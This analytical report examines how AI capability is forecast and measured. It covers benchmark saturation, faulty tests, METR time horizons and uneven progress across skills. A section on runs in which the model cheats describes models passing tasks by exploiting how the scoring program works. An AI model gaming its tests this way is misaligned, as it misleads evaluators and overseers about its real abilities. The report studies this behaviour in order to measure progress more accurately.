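| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | Under 10% | 41% (December 2025), 53% (June 2026), 65% with tools | Not saturated |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Under 5% | 54% (December 2025) | AI above the human average of 60% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | About 5% | 88% (June 2026), 98% (September 2026) | Saturated after 14 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Under 1% | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software (September 2026) | Saturated after six months with OpenAI's software only |

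The developers reported the December 2025 scores themselves, and Buntz (2025) collected them in *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* before anyone had verified them. The 53 percent on Humanity's Last Exam comes from Artificial Analysis's run of Claude Fable 5, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*. The 65 percent, for Claude Fable 5.1 with tools, comes from noze.

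Two of these four tests went from nearly impossible for AI to almost perfectly solved in well under half the time the European Union needed for its AI Act. If a law used one of them to measure AI, the test could be obsolete by the day the law took effect. Developers also switch to newer tests. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports results on newer tests such as Agents' Last Exam, which covers multi-step professional work.

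### Broken questions and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified gives a model a report of a bug in a real open-source program and accepts the model's fix if the program then passes a set of tests. Some of these tests are so narrow that they reject correct fixes, which lowers scores. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and reported in February 2026 that at least 59 percent had such tests. It also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems during training, which raises scores because a model can repeat an answer instead of working it out. A score could therefore understate or overstate a model's ability, and nobody can tell which from the score alone. SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, also uses tests to judge each fix, so narrow tests can lower its scores too.

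New questions are one way to check for leaked answers. According to noze, GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software weaknesses, but 39 percent on a version rebuilt from weaknesses that became known in the previous three months. The new questions may also be harder, which would explain part of the gap. Either way, an official worried about attacks on networks would draw very different conclusions from the two scores.

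### Software around the model

Every test needs software, called a harness, to pass the task to the model and carry out its answers. A harness can also help the model, for example by managing its notes on what it has already tried. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, the same model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7 percent on the games of ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, which is the same for every developer, and 99.9 percent with one that rival developers could not use.

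Which number to use depends on the question. To measure a trend, a forecaster needs the standard harness, because otherwise she counts improvements in the software as improvements in the model. The higher number is more relevant for judging what the most dangerous system could do, since a developer or a well-funded attacker can also build special software. Even a score of 99.9 percent is little evidence of how a system would do in messier settings, because, as ARC Prize stressed, the test's puzzles are closed worlds in which the same action always has the same effect.

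### Changed task sets

Organisations that run benchmarks replace faulty or outdated tasks, which improves the test but means that scores from before and after the change can't be compared directly. Claude Fable 5 scored 64.9 on the Artificial Analysis index in June 2026, when the index combined ten tests. By late July the index combined nine, and the same model scored 60, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. In November Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports. Anyone who compared the June and November scores would wrongly conclude that the frontier had not moved in five months.

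The ECI has a milder form of this problem, because Epoch AI re-estimates all the scores whenever it adds data. Claude Opus 5 scored 159 at its launch in July 2026 and 161.6 in the 1 September table. If a law had imposed duties on every model scoring above 160, Opus 5 would have become subject to them that summer even though the model hadn't changed. A rule that uses such an index would have to specify which edition of the scores applies.

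### Costa's audit

To turn a forecast of computing power into a forecast of ability, forecasters need to know how the two have moved together in the past. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, checked whether the public data allow this. He collected records on 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026, and only seven had both a training compute estimate and a METR time horizon.

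Estimates of training compute existed for all 35 open-weight systems but for only 8 of the 27 closed ones. None of the closed systems from 2026 had an estimate, so compute was unknown for the most capable systems. Time horizons, which measure ability, existed for 26 systems, all closed. Only seven systems, from a few developers, had both figures, which is too few to separate the effect of computing power from that of better algorithms or data. A regulator could supply some of the missing estimates by requiring developers to report the training compute of their largest models, in confidence if necessary.

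Costa also found that 52 of the 71 substantive results in his records came from METR's time-horizon programme. If METR's tasks are unrepresentative, all 52 results share the error, so they can't count as 52 separate pieces of evidence. The scale also changed when METR revised its task set. On the seven systems that METR measured with both versions, a doubling of the time horizon on the old version corresponded to growth by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. That factor is uncertain with so few systems, but a forecaster who joined the two series without adjusting them could mistake a change in the test for faster progress.

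Costa picked this sample by hand, partly to compare compute with ability, so these percentages are not a survey of the whole field. The shortage of data on closed models is harder to dismiss, because most forecasts are about those models. Costa still thinks forecasting is possible, but he wants forecasters to publish the exact target, the benchmark version, the harness and computing budget, which data are missing, and how far their sources depend on one another. He also wants them to test their method on past data under rules fixed in advance.

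### Whether several trends can corroborate one another

A fault in one benchmark matters less if trends from different tests agree. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code with only five attempts and no outside tools. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each series and checked how well each curve predicted later results, mainly those of the next six months. They repeated this as they added data.

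Progress sped up on three of the four measures. A pair of straight lines fit all three best, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several curves that keep getting steeper also predicted these measures well. The data so far can't rule those curves out, and by 2028 they would be well above the straight-line forecast. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no speed-up, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to reveal a change reliably.

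The three measures that agree are less independent than they look. The mathematics index uses FrontierMath and two other tests that the ECI also uses, so we should expect the two to move together. METR's tasks are a better check because they are not among the 38 benchmarks Ho and colleagues used. METR's researchers found that the time horizon's growth rate rose by a factor of about 1.75 in 2024, close to the 1.95 for the capability index.

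Broken questions and leaked answers are unlikely to explain this agreement, because they would have to distort separate sets of tests by similar amounts at about the same time. A bias that all the tests share could much more easily explain it. As Epoch AI notes, the three measures that sped up consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, so developers can train models by rewarding correct answers. The official can put some trust in the projected pace for hacking exercises, which a computer can also mark, but she has much less reason to expect the same pace in work that only people can judge.

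## Measuring progress by the length of tasks

The capability index tracks how fast models improve, but an official cannot tell from a score of 184 what work a model can do. METR's time horizon uses a more familiar unit, the time a skilled person needs for a task. The horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long the model works on it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

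### From test runs to a trend

METR gets from a set of tasks to a doubling time in six steps.

1. It collects tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has clear instructions and a result that a program can check. Each must also be a single piece of work, so METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.
2. It pays skilled professionals, who average about five years of relevant experience, to do the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks.
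3. It gives the model tools, adjusts the setup on a small practice set, and then runs the model six times on each task in a larger set.
4. It looks for runs in which the model cheated. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, staff flag others by hand, and several reviewers decide how to score them.
5. It fits an S-curve to the results, with the logarithm of human time on the horizontal axis and the chance of success on the vertical axis. The 50 and 80 percent horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those two success rates.
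6. It plots the horizons of record-setting models against their release dates and fits a straight line to the logarithms. The slope of that line gives the doubling time.

The curve in the fifth step has the formula

p = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the 50 percent horizon, and σ is the same S-curve as in the capability index. The slope, β, describes how sharply p falls as tasks get longer.

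The 80 percent horizon depends heavily on the slope. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that, on METR's original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80 percent horizon of only 27 minutes. Those two points imply a slope of about 0.58, which is rather flat. By the formula, the model would complete 72 percent of one-hour tasks and 40 percent of ten-hour tasks.

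Extending the same curve to 99 percent gives a horizon of about seven seconds, but that figure is meaningless because METR's tasks were never meant to measure such high reliability. Measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could ruin the estimate. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a 50 percent standard leaves out reliability, which he considers the main weakness of generative AI. METR replies that it expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, because the 50 and 80 percent horizons have grown at similar rates. That is a reasonable guess about the rate of growth, but it does not give the 99 percent horizon itself.

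A model with a 50 percent success rate can succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who learns which tasks the model always completes can rely on it for those.

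### The series since March 2025

METR introduced the method in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, which found that the time a task takes people strongly predicted whether a model would complete it. The 50 percent horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR predicted that within five years AI would be able to do many software tasks that take people a month. The best model then had a horizon of about an hour, and a working month is about 167 hours, which is 7.4 doublings longer. At seven months each, those doublings would take until the middle of 2029.

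Models soon became too good for the original tasks, most of which took people eight hours or less. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228, and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. With the new set, the doubling time was 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in regularisation, a setting that limits how closely a fitted curve follows noisy data. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon, for example, fell from 14.5 hours to about 12.

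Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives rounded horizons for some of the best-known models in the series.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

Between o1 and Opus 4.6, the horizon grew 18-fold in 14 months, a doubling every 3.4 months. But METR's 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The doubling time would be 4.7 months at the low end of that interval and 2.1 months at the high end. Even 4.7 months is faster than the average of 196 days (about 6.4 months), so progress on these tasks has almost certainly sped up, though the interval is too wide to tell by how much.

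METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to February 2026, calls the new set of tasks "nearly saturated" too. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

On 20 November 2026, METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which evaluated public models on abilities that matter for AI research. These abilities "are getting harder to measure," according to the paper's full title. The update includes tasks that take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities are still growing exponentially,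 though models do worse on tasks that require judgement than on coding.

### How soon AI could do a month's work

Extrapolating a horizon requires a starting point, a target and a doubling time. The target here is a working month of 167 hours. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* reports that Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, estimated that the best models available in late 2026 can do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd inferred this from Anthropic's internal capability index rather than measuring it, and his estimate is well above the 16 hours at which METR considered its earlier tasks unreliable.

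An increase from 40 hours to 167 is a factor of 4.2, or 2.06 doublings. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates from METR's January data that time horizons are growing tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months. The increase would take about seven months at that rate and about 13 months at the 196-day rate. The table repeats the calculation from METR's own figures for Mythos, including the 80 percent horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes.

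| Starting point | Success rate | Doublings needed | Date at 3.6 months | Date at 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours, November 2026 (Todd) | 50% | 2.06 | July 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 16 hours, May 2026 (METR) | 50% | 3.38 | May 2027 | March 2028 |
| 3.1 hours, May 2026 (METR) | 80% | 5.75 | January 2028 | June 2029 |

Using Todd's estimate instead of METR's measurement changes the date by two or three months. Requiring 80 percent reliability instead of 50 delays it by six to eight months at the fast rate and about 15 to 18 months at the slow one. The official whose rule applies to companies from 2028 should therefore expect AI to complete some month-long software tasks by about the time the rule takes effect. It is much less clear whether AI will complete them dependably by then, and that depends mostly on which doubling time holds.

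A horizon of a month also might not mean that AI could do a month of an experienced employee's work. METR's tasks are self-contained, and its testers, whom METR compares to new employees or freelancers, know nothing about the project beforehand. Someone who already knows the code might need much less time, so a task that takes the testers a month could take the person who normally does it a week. AI also succeeds much less often on AI companies' own work than these horizons suggest.

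### Few long tasks

The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because METR had few tasks that the model could not do. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. Once a model completes most of the longest tasks, the results show that its horizon is long but put almost no upper limit on it. Lee reports that David Rein, a researcher at METR, urged readers to take the organisation's warnings about noise in this estimate literally.

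A flat curve makes the problem worse. At the slope implied by Opus 4.5's two horizons, a model that raised its success rate at the old horizon from 50 to 55 percent would lengthen its horizon by about 40 percent. It could gain those five points by succeeding on a few more tasks.

*You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, another LessWrong post, argues that the intervals are too wide to show anything but the trend over several years. It notes that METR's intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Sonnet, released 15 months later, was plainly much better. Wide intervals are a good reason not to read much into a single new record, but they are a weaker objection to the long-run trend, because the difference between four minutes and 12 hours is far larger than any interval.

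*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) illustrates how the noise affects forecasts. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50 percent horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours, but she raised her estimate in case the faster recent trend was real. About five weeks later, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, doesn't take that number literally, but she concluded that her forecast was much too conservative.

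### Uncertain human times

METR's estimates of how long tasks take people are uncertain too. Long tasks are expensive to test on people, so METR more often guesses how long they take. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, also criticises METR for relying on a very small and biased sample of people. Most of them went to one of the world's top 100 universities, so they are not typical programmers.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to test how much these problems matter. METR treats the time humans need for each task as exactly known and ignores the people who tried the task and failed. Those people would presumably have needed longer than the ones who succeeded, so leaving them out makes tasks look shorter than they are. Counting them raised the models' horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error as large as the typical difference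 between two testers would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of this analysis. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, the trend line moves up or down but its slope stays the same. An error of a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which would shift the date of the month-of-work forecast by about four months at the fast rate and eight at the slow one. The doubling time could be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger testers. The long tasks would then look too short compared with the others, and METR would be underestimating growth. ErnestScribbler could not check this and has asked METR for the data.

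A tenfold increase in human time may also not mean the same increase in difficulty everywhere on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without METR's assumption that difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere it rose in close to a straight line. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

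The best models crossed this easy stretch between GPT-4 in March 2023 and o1 in December 2024, so some of the speed-up that METR dates to 2024 may come from the scale rather than from faster progress. But the easy stretch can't explain why the horizon kept doubling every three or four months after o1, when the models were already past 30 minutes.

### Runs in which the model cheats

Some models complete a task by exploiting a flaw in the test, for example by finding out how the scoring program works and producing whatever it checks for. METR then has to decide how to count the run. Treating it as a failure lowers the model's horizon, treating it as a success raises it, and discarding it usually gives something in between. None of these is clearly right, because the model might have been able to do the task without the exploit, or might have used the exploit because it couldn't.

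How METR counted runs in which a model cheated made little difference while cheating was rare. In June 2026, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted them, and METR did not consider these figures robust. The highest figure is about 25 times the lowest, a difference of 4.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, the model could be well behind the trend or more than a year ahead of it.

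An official who wants to use time horizons in a rule should therefore ask for all three numbers. For a company that wants to hire out an AI programmer, a run that succeeds by exploiting a flaw in the test is useless, so the low figure is more relevant. But if the rule is about systems that break into networks, skill at finding such flaws may itself be evidence of the dangerous ability.

### The dispute over exponential growth

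METR fits an exponential curve, on which the horizon doubles at regular intervals with no limit. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 9 February 2026) disputes this. It fits a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve whose early part looks exponential, to the horizons of 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. On the fitted curve, growth began to slow after an inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper was published. METR had reported that fitting the same kind of curve put the inflection point far in the future.

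Much of the difference comes from how they measure errors. METR fits its line to the logarithms of the horizons, so a 10 percent error counts the same for a weak model as for a strong one. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizons themselves, so the longest ones dominate. A 10 percent error in GPT-5's horizon is about 14 minutes, while a twofold error in GPT-4's is about 4 minutes and, once squared, counts less than a tenth as much. Their curve therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models, which cover about a year of progress.

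The sigmoid's error was about a twelfth of that of METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair because METR did not choose its curve to minimise that error. A sigmoid also has an extra parameter. METR objects to sigmoids because, when the data cover only the early part of the curve, small changes in the data can greatly change the predicted ceiling.

Ge and colleagues also propose a more elaborate model, in which ability is the product of the base model's strength and its reasoning, each following its own sigmoid. The inflection point was 21 November 2024 for the base model and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. They prove that the product of several such curves, evenly spaced in time, grows roughly exponentially, but at a gradually slowing rate, until the last curve levels off. In their view, the steady trend came from a series of separate breakthroughs and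 will end unless new ones arrive.

They also fitted a version in which both parts grow exponentially, and its error was 2,875, against 204 for the two sigmoids. This is weaker evidence against exponential growth than it looks. If reasoning contributes almost nothing, the exponential version becomes METR's simple curve, whose error was only 340. The exponential version could therefore have fitted at least that well, so its poor result must come partly from how they estimated it.

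Their simple sigmoid has already proved wrong. A sigmoid reaches half its maximum at its inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after that point with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in the data they used, so the curve's maximum could not be much more than four and a half hours. On METR's newer tasks, GPT-5's horizon is about three hours, which would raise the maximum to about six. Mythos reached at least 16 hours the following spring, and the change of tasks cannot explain a gap that large.

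The two-part model is harder to test because it allows rapid growth until mid-2026. But by the time a sigmoid reaches its inflection point, its percentage growth has fallen to half the initial rate. Under this model, the doubling time should therefore have lengthened noticeably by the summer of 2026, and further by November. METR's November update found that some abilities were still growing exponentially, and GPT-6 Astra scored slightly above the trend for reasoning models on the capability index in September. Both results count against the model, but five months is a short test when the measurements are this noisy.

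Ge and colleagues did not claim to make a rigorous forecast, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible. Their main point, which still holds, was that a good fit to past data cannot show whether growth will continue. METR's straight line does not model what causes the growth, so it can't be used to predict when the next breakthrough won't come. A regulator has good grounds for planning on continued growth through 2027, but those grounds weaken with each year after that.

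### Converting index points into hours

Many models have capability scores but no time horizon measured by METR, so some forecasters use a rule of thumb to estimate the horizon from the score. Naam reports that, among the models METR has tested, five points on the ECI correspond to about one doubling of the 80 percent time horizon.

The rule fits the known growth rates fairly well. Reasoning models have gained about 14 points a year, which the rule converts to 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.3 months. But the rule comes from METR's measurements, so this fit doesn't independently confirm METR's trend. If those measurements are wrong for long tasks, the converted horizons will be wrong too.

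It can also make an estimate look more reliable than it is. Todd's 30 to 40 hours came from Anthropic's internal index, which isn't comparable with the public ECI. The conversion is also exponential, so small errors grow quickly. GPT-6 Astra is 17 points above GPT-5, so its 80 percent horizon should be about 11 times as long at five points per doubling, 19 times at four, and 7 times at six.

Applied to the earlier projections for the start of 2028, the rule gives a very wide range. Naam's comparison with company data implies that it puts the 80 percent horizon of the best systems in late 2026 at roughly six to nine hours. Starting from nine hours and Astra's index score of 167:

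| Growth of the index | ECI at the start of 2028 | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Slows to 6 points a year in 2027 | 176 | About 31 hours |
| Continues at 14 points a year | 184 | About 95 hours |
| Doubles to 28 points a year in 2027 | 198 | About 660 hours |

These horizons run from less than a week of work to about four months. Even the shortest is about ten times the 3 hours 6 minutes that METR measured for Mythos, and all of them are far longer than any of the tasks behind the rule. The official could use them to decide how long the tasks in her tests should be. If she commissions practice networks that take a professional two days to break into, the best systems may be able to break into nearly all of them by the time her regulation takes effect, even if progress slows.

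## Which abilities advance first and which lag

The official's practice networks suit AI unusually well, because a computer can check immediately whether an attack has succeeded. Most professional work can't be checked this way, and AI tends to be worse at it. Researchers call this pattern jaggedness, meaning that a system can be expert at some tasks and weak at others that people find no harder.

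On the evidence up to December 2026, mathematics and programming advance first, and hacking shares the features that make them advance quickly. Open-ended judgement, learning on the job and physical work lag. There are four common explanations. Training works best when a computer can check the result. Slow feedback gives a model little to learn from. Text and code are plentiful, while records of physical and unspoken skills are scarce. Models do not retain what they learn while they work. These explanations overlap, but they make different predictions, so each can be partly tested.

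### Work a computer can check

Developers improve models partly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model so that successful attempts become more likely. This works best on verifiable tasks, whose results a program can check quickly.

Suppose a model solves a type of problem once in 100 attempts. If a program can mark an attempt in one second, the developer gets a success to learn from every 100 seconds. If an expert needs an hour to mark each attempt, finding a success takes 100 hours of the expert's time, and a second expert might not agree that the attempt succeeded.

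If this explanation is right, the speed-up since the first reasoning models should be largest in programming and mathematics. The three measures that sped up do consist mostly of those subjects. WeirdML V2, the one measure that didn't, fits the explanation less well because a computer can score its results too. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at tasks with a similarly restricted setup. If so, AI will improve quickly at a task that a computer can check only when developers also train for it.

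Some of the pattern may come from what researchers measure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program has to score them, and that they leave out messy real work. Forecasters therefore have plenty of data on abilities that advance quickly and little on those that lag. Even in technical work, AI can fail at tasks that can be checked. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of tasks in writing code for running finished models.

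A benchmark graded by people is some evidence against the explanation that AI advances first on tasks a program can check. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the OECD, cites this 2025 benchmark of digital tasks from 44 occupations, ranging from industrial engineers to nurses. Expert graders found a leading system's work as good as a person's, or better, 47.6 percent of the time. A program could not have graded much of that work, so skill from checkable tasks probably carries over to other tasks, at least partly. But the tasks were precisely specified, so the system did not have to decide what needed doing, which is the hard part of many jobs.

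Breaking in is the easiest part of a security tester's job to check, since the attacker either gets access or doesn't. A developer can build thousands of practice networks and train a model on them. It is much harder to grade how well a tester agrees limits with a client or judges which weaknesses matter to the business. AI should therefore reach a professional standard at breaking in, the dangerous part of the job, before it can do the whole job. A rule that took effect only once AI could replace a security tester would probably come too late.

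### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics is the clearest example of fast progress. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. A model can write a proof, let Lean find the errors and try again, without anyone reading the drafts. The FrontierMath benchmark uses problems with known answers, but proof assistants can also check proofs for problems that nobody has solved before.

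In November 2026, thezvi's newsletter *AI #196* reported that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their field. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. At 500 lines a day, one person would need about 95 years to read the original and five months for the short version.

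A claimed proof, a proof that specialists have reviewed and a proof that Lean has accepted deserve different amounts of trust. Lean checks that a conclusion follows from the definitions and axioms in the file, which is a stricter test than most published proofs get. People still have to read the final statement and everything it depends on to confirm that the definitions express what mathematicians mean by the Riemann Hypothesis, but that is a far smaller job than reading the proof. thezvi's newsletter can only report such a result, so number theorists' reading of the formal statement matters more.

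The same newsletter credits Anthropic with proving that VP is not equal to VNP. Whether the two are equal is an algebraic analogue of the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The result does not settle P versus NP, as thezvi notes. It deserves more weight if a proof assistant or independent specialists have confirmed it.

If the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis holds up, it will be evidence against the view that AI systems mostly memorise and interpolate, since no model can have memorised a proof that nobody had written. Hobbs and colleagues report that some experts hold this view and think the systems' vast knowledge hides weak reasoning, which would mean that progress eventually hits a ceiling. The proof is weaker evidence about what AI can do alone, because a mathematician took part. A forecaster would want to know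 whether the mathematician or the AI chose the approach and noticed when it was failing.

Fast progress in mathematics can also create security risks. Encryption depends on mathematical problems that nobody can solve quickly, so a system might threaten it without being any better at hacking. A week after reporting the proof, thezvi described in *AI #197* a joint statement by three US agencies on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. The US government and eight companies, including Google and Microsoft, urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography (encryption designed to resist quantum computers). He was still waiting for the situation to become clear, but a regulator who monitored only hacking tests could miss a threat of this kind.

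### Work that needs judgement

METR's November update included tasks that require judgement and matter for automating AI research. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI. METR's researchers scored the designs and, by this account, considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

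This result comes from a summary of a press report, so it is safer to conclude that the designs were poor than that none were useful. A count of zero can also be imprecise if the staff scored only a few designs. If a quarter of a system's designs were useful and the staff scored ten, they would still find no useful ones about 6 percent of the time. "Useful" may also be a very high standard for people who design evaluations for a living, since they have no use for a sound design if they already have a similar one.

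Both tasks consist of text, so a shortage of records of physical work can't explain the results. Neither can be checked automatically, which fits the first explanation. But a low score for the designs could mean either that the models lack judgement or that good evaluations are rare whoever designs them. To find out, researchers would have to mark designs by models and by people without knowing which were which. The philosophy task is clearer evidence because people did better at it, although somebody had to decide what score each argument deserved. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the move to more creative evaluations and was not surprised by the results, but said much more work was needed.

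Writing shows why judgement is hard to train. thezvi considers AI systems "remarkably bad" at writing. He quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who gives models the lead-up to a scene from an obscure detective novel and asks what comes next. She finds they write better when asked to predict the text than when asked to write it. She thinks OpenAI's Astra is far ahead of its rivals at writing, while the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks calls Google's Gemini Neon great at it. If two experienced readers prefer different models, a developer has no dependable score to train towards.

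Piper's experience also suggests that judgement is improving. She found Google's newest models very good at running an experiment and picking out what mattered in the results, and they suggested some further work she had not thought of. One user's impression is weak evidence, but it concerns the kind of skill METR's tasks were meant to test.

### Slow feedback

Some decisions have clear results that take a long time to arrive. A software test that runs in a minute can give more than 500,000 results in a year, while a year-long research programme gives only one, and its success may be due to luck or somebody else's work. *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, makes the same point about strategic decisions, whose consequences emerge slowly and are hard to trace to any one action.

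If this explanation is right, AI should be better at carrying out experiments than at choosing them. Consistent with this, OpenAI reports that its own agents still struggle with research judgement and with planning experiments, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026). But good research is also hard to define, which may be part of the reason they struggle.

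Developers could avoid some of the delay by training models on past decisions whose outcomes are known. This should help most with predicting events and less with choosing a strategy, because the records seldom show what would have happened if people had chosen differently.

### Scarce records

Developers can collect huge amounts of text and code from the internet, but there are few records of how a nurse turns a patient or how a mechanic feels that a bolt is about to give way. If this explanation is right, AI will be weaker wherever records are scarce, even when the task is no harder.

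Comparing languages is a fairly clean way to test how the amount of written material affects AI performance. A logic puzzle is about equally hard for people in any language they speak well, but some languages have far less written material than others. Hobbs and colleagues report that AI systems have matched people on a translation benchmark for widely spoken languages, but perform substantially worse on reasoning tasks in languages with little text. Because the answers are the same in every language, differences in how easily a computer can check them can't explain the drop.

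Physical work fits the prediction too. In November 2024, the OECD's experts rated the best object-handling systems at only level 2 of 5. A typical system was a robotic arm in a tightly controlled factory. The experts noted that such systems can still affect jobs where a company can standardise the objects and the surroundings.

The podcast host Dwarkesh (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, thinks the shortage of recordings is a symptom of current models not learning as people do. A person can learn to operate today's robots by remote control with very little practice and then do useful work with them, so the hardware must be good enough. A system that learned as people do wouldn't need many recordings. With current models, companies have to go into a thousand homes to teach robots to pick up dishes and fold laundry.

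If a shortage of records is the bottleneck in robotics, robots will improve gradually, one kind of work at a time, as companies collect more recordings, which would give regulators plenty of warning. If the learning method is the bottleneck, progress could stay slow for years and then arrive in many kinds of work at once, with little warning. The evidence from languages shows that records matter for current models, but not whether a better learner would still need them.

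### Learning on the job

A new employee who gets a correction on Monday usually remembers it on Tuesday. A model's weights stay the same after the developer finishes training, so practice doesn't make it more skilled. It can still use whatever is in its context window, the text it can process at one time, so it can take notes and read them later.

Dwarkesh sees evidence of this limit in how AI companies spend their money. They buy custom training tasks that teach AI models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He quotes the researcher Beren Millidge as saying that companies spend billions of dollars on doctors and other experts to write questions and example answers. Dwarkesh argues that most of this preparation would soon be pointless if models were about to learn on the job, and that if they aren't, AGI is not imminent.

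He considers two replies. The first is that teaching a skill once in training may be more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it again for each customer. He accepts this for common tools such as browsers. The second is that it may be enough to build an AI researcher with these clumsy methods and let it discover how to make models learn properly. He finds this very implausible, because the researcher would lack a basic ability that children have.

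The spending is decent evidence of what companies expect in the next few years, but the argument about AI researchers is weaker. If the Riemann Hypothesis proof holds up, it would show that a model that forgets between tasks can still contribute to some of the hardest intellectual work. AI research depends more on slow and expensive experiments than mathematics does, so success in mathematics doesn't guarantee success in AI research. Still, a system may be able to discover how children learn without being able to learn that way itself.

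If this explanation is right, AI will compare worst with people who have been in the same job for years, because it can't build up experience as they do. METR's testers were new to each project, so comparisons with them may overstate the models' abilities. A better test would compare AI systems with both newcomers and long-serving staff on the same work.

### The barriers experts named

AISI asked experts inside and outside the institute what still keeps AI from automating most cognitive work. It identified eight limitations from these interviews, a literature review and a workshop. It mostly chose people who expect that scaling up language models will be enough, because it wanted to study the barriers to AGI in the near future. The results therefore don't represent the whole field, but they show that even people who expect the current approach to succeed saw a good deal left to fix.

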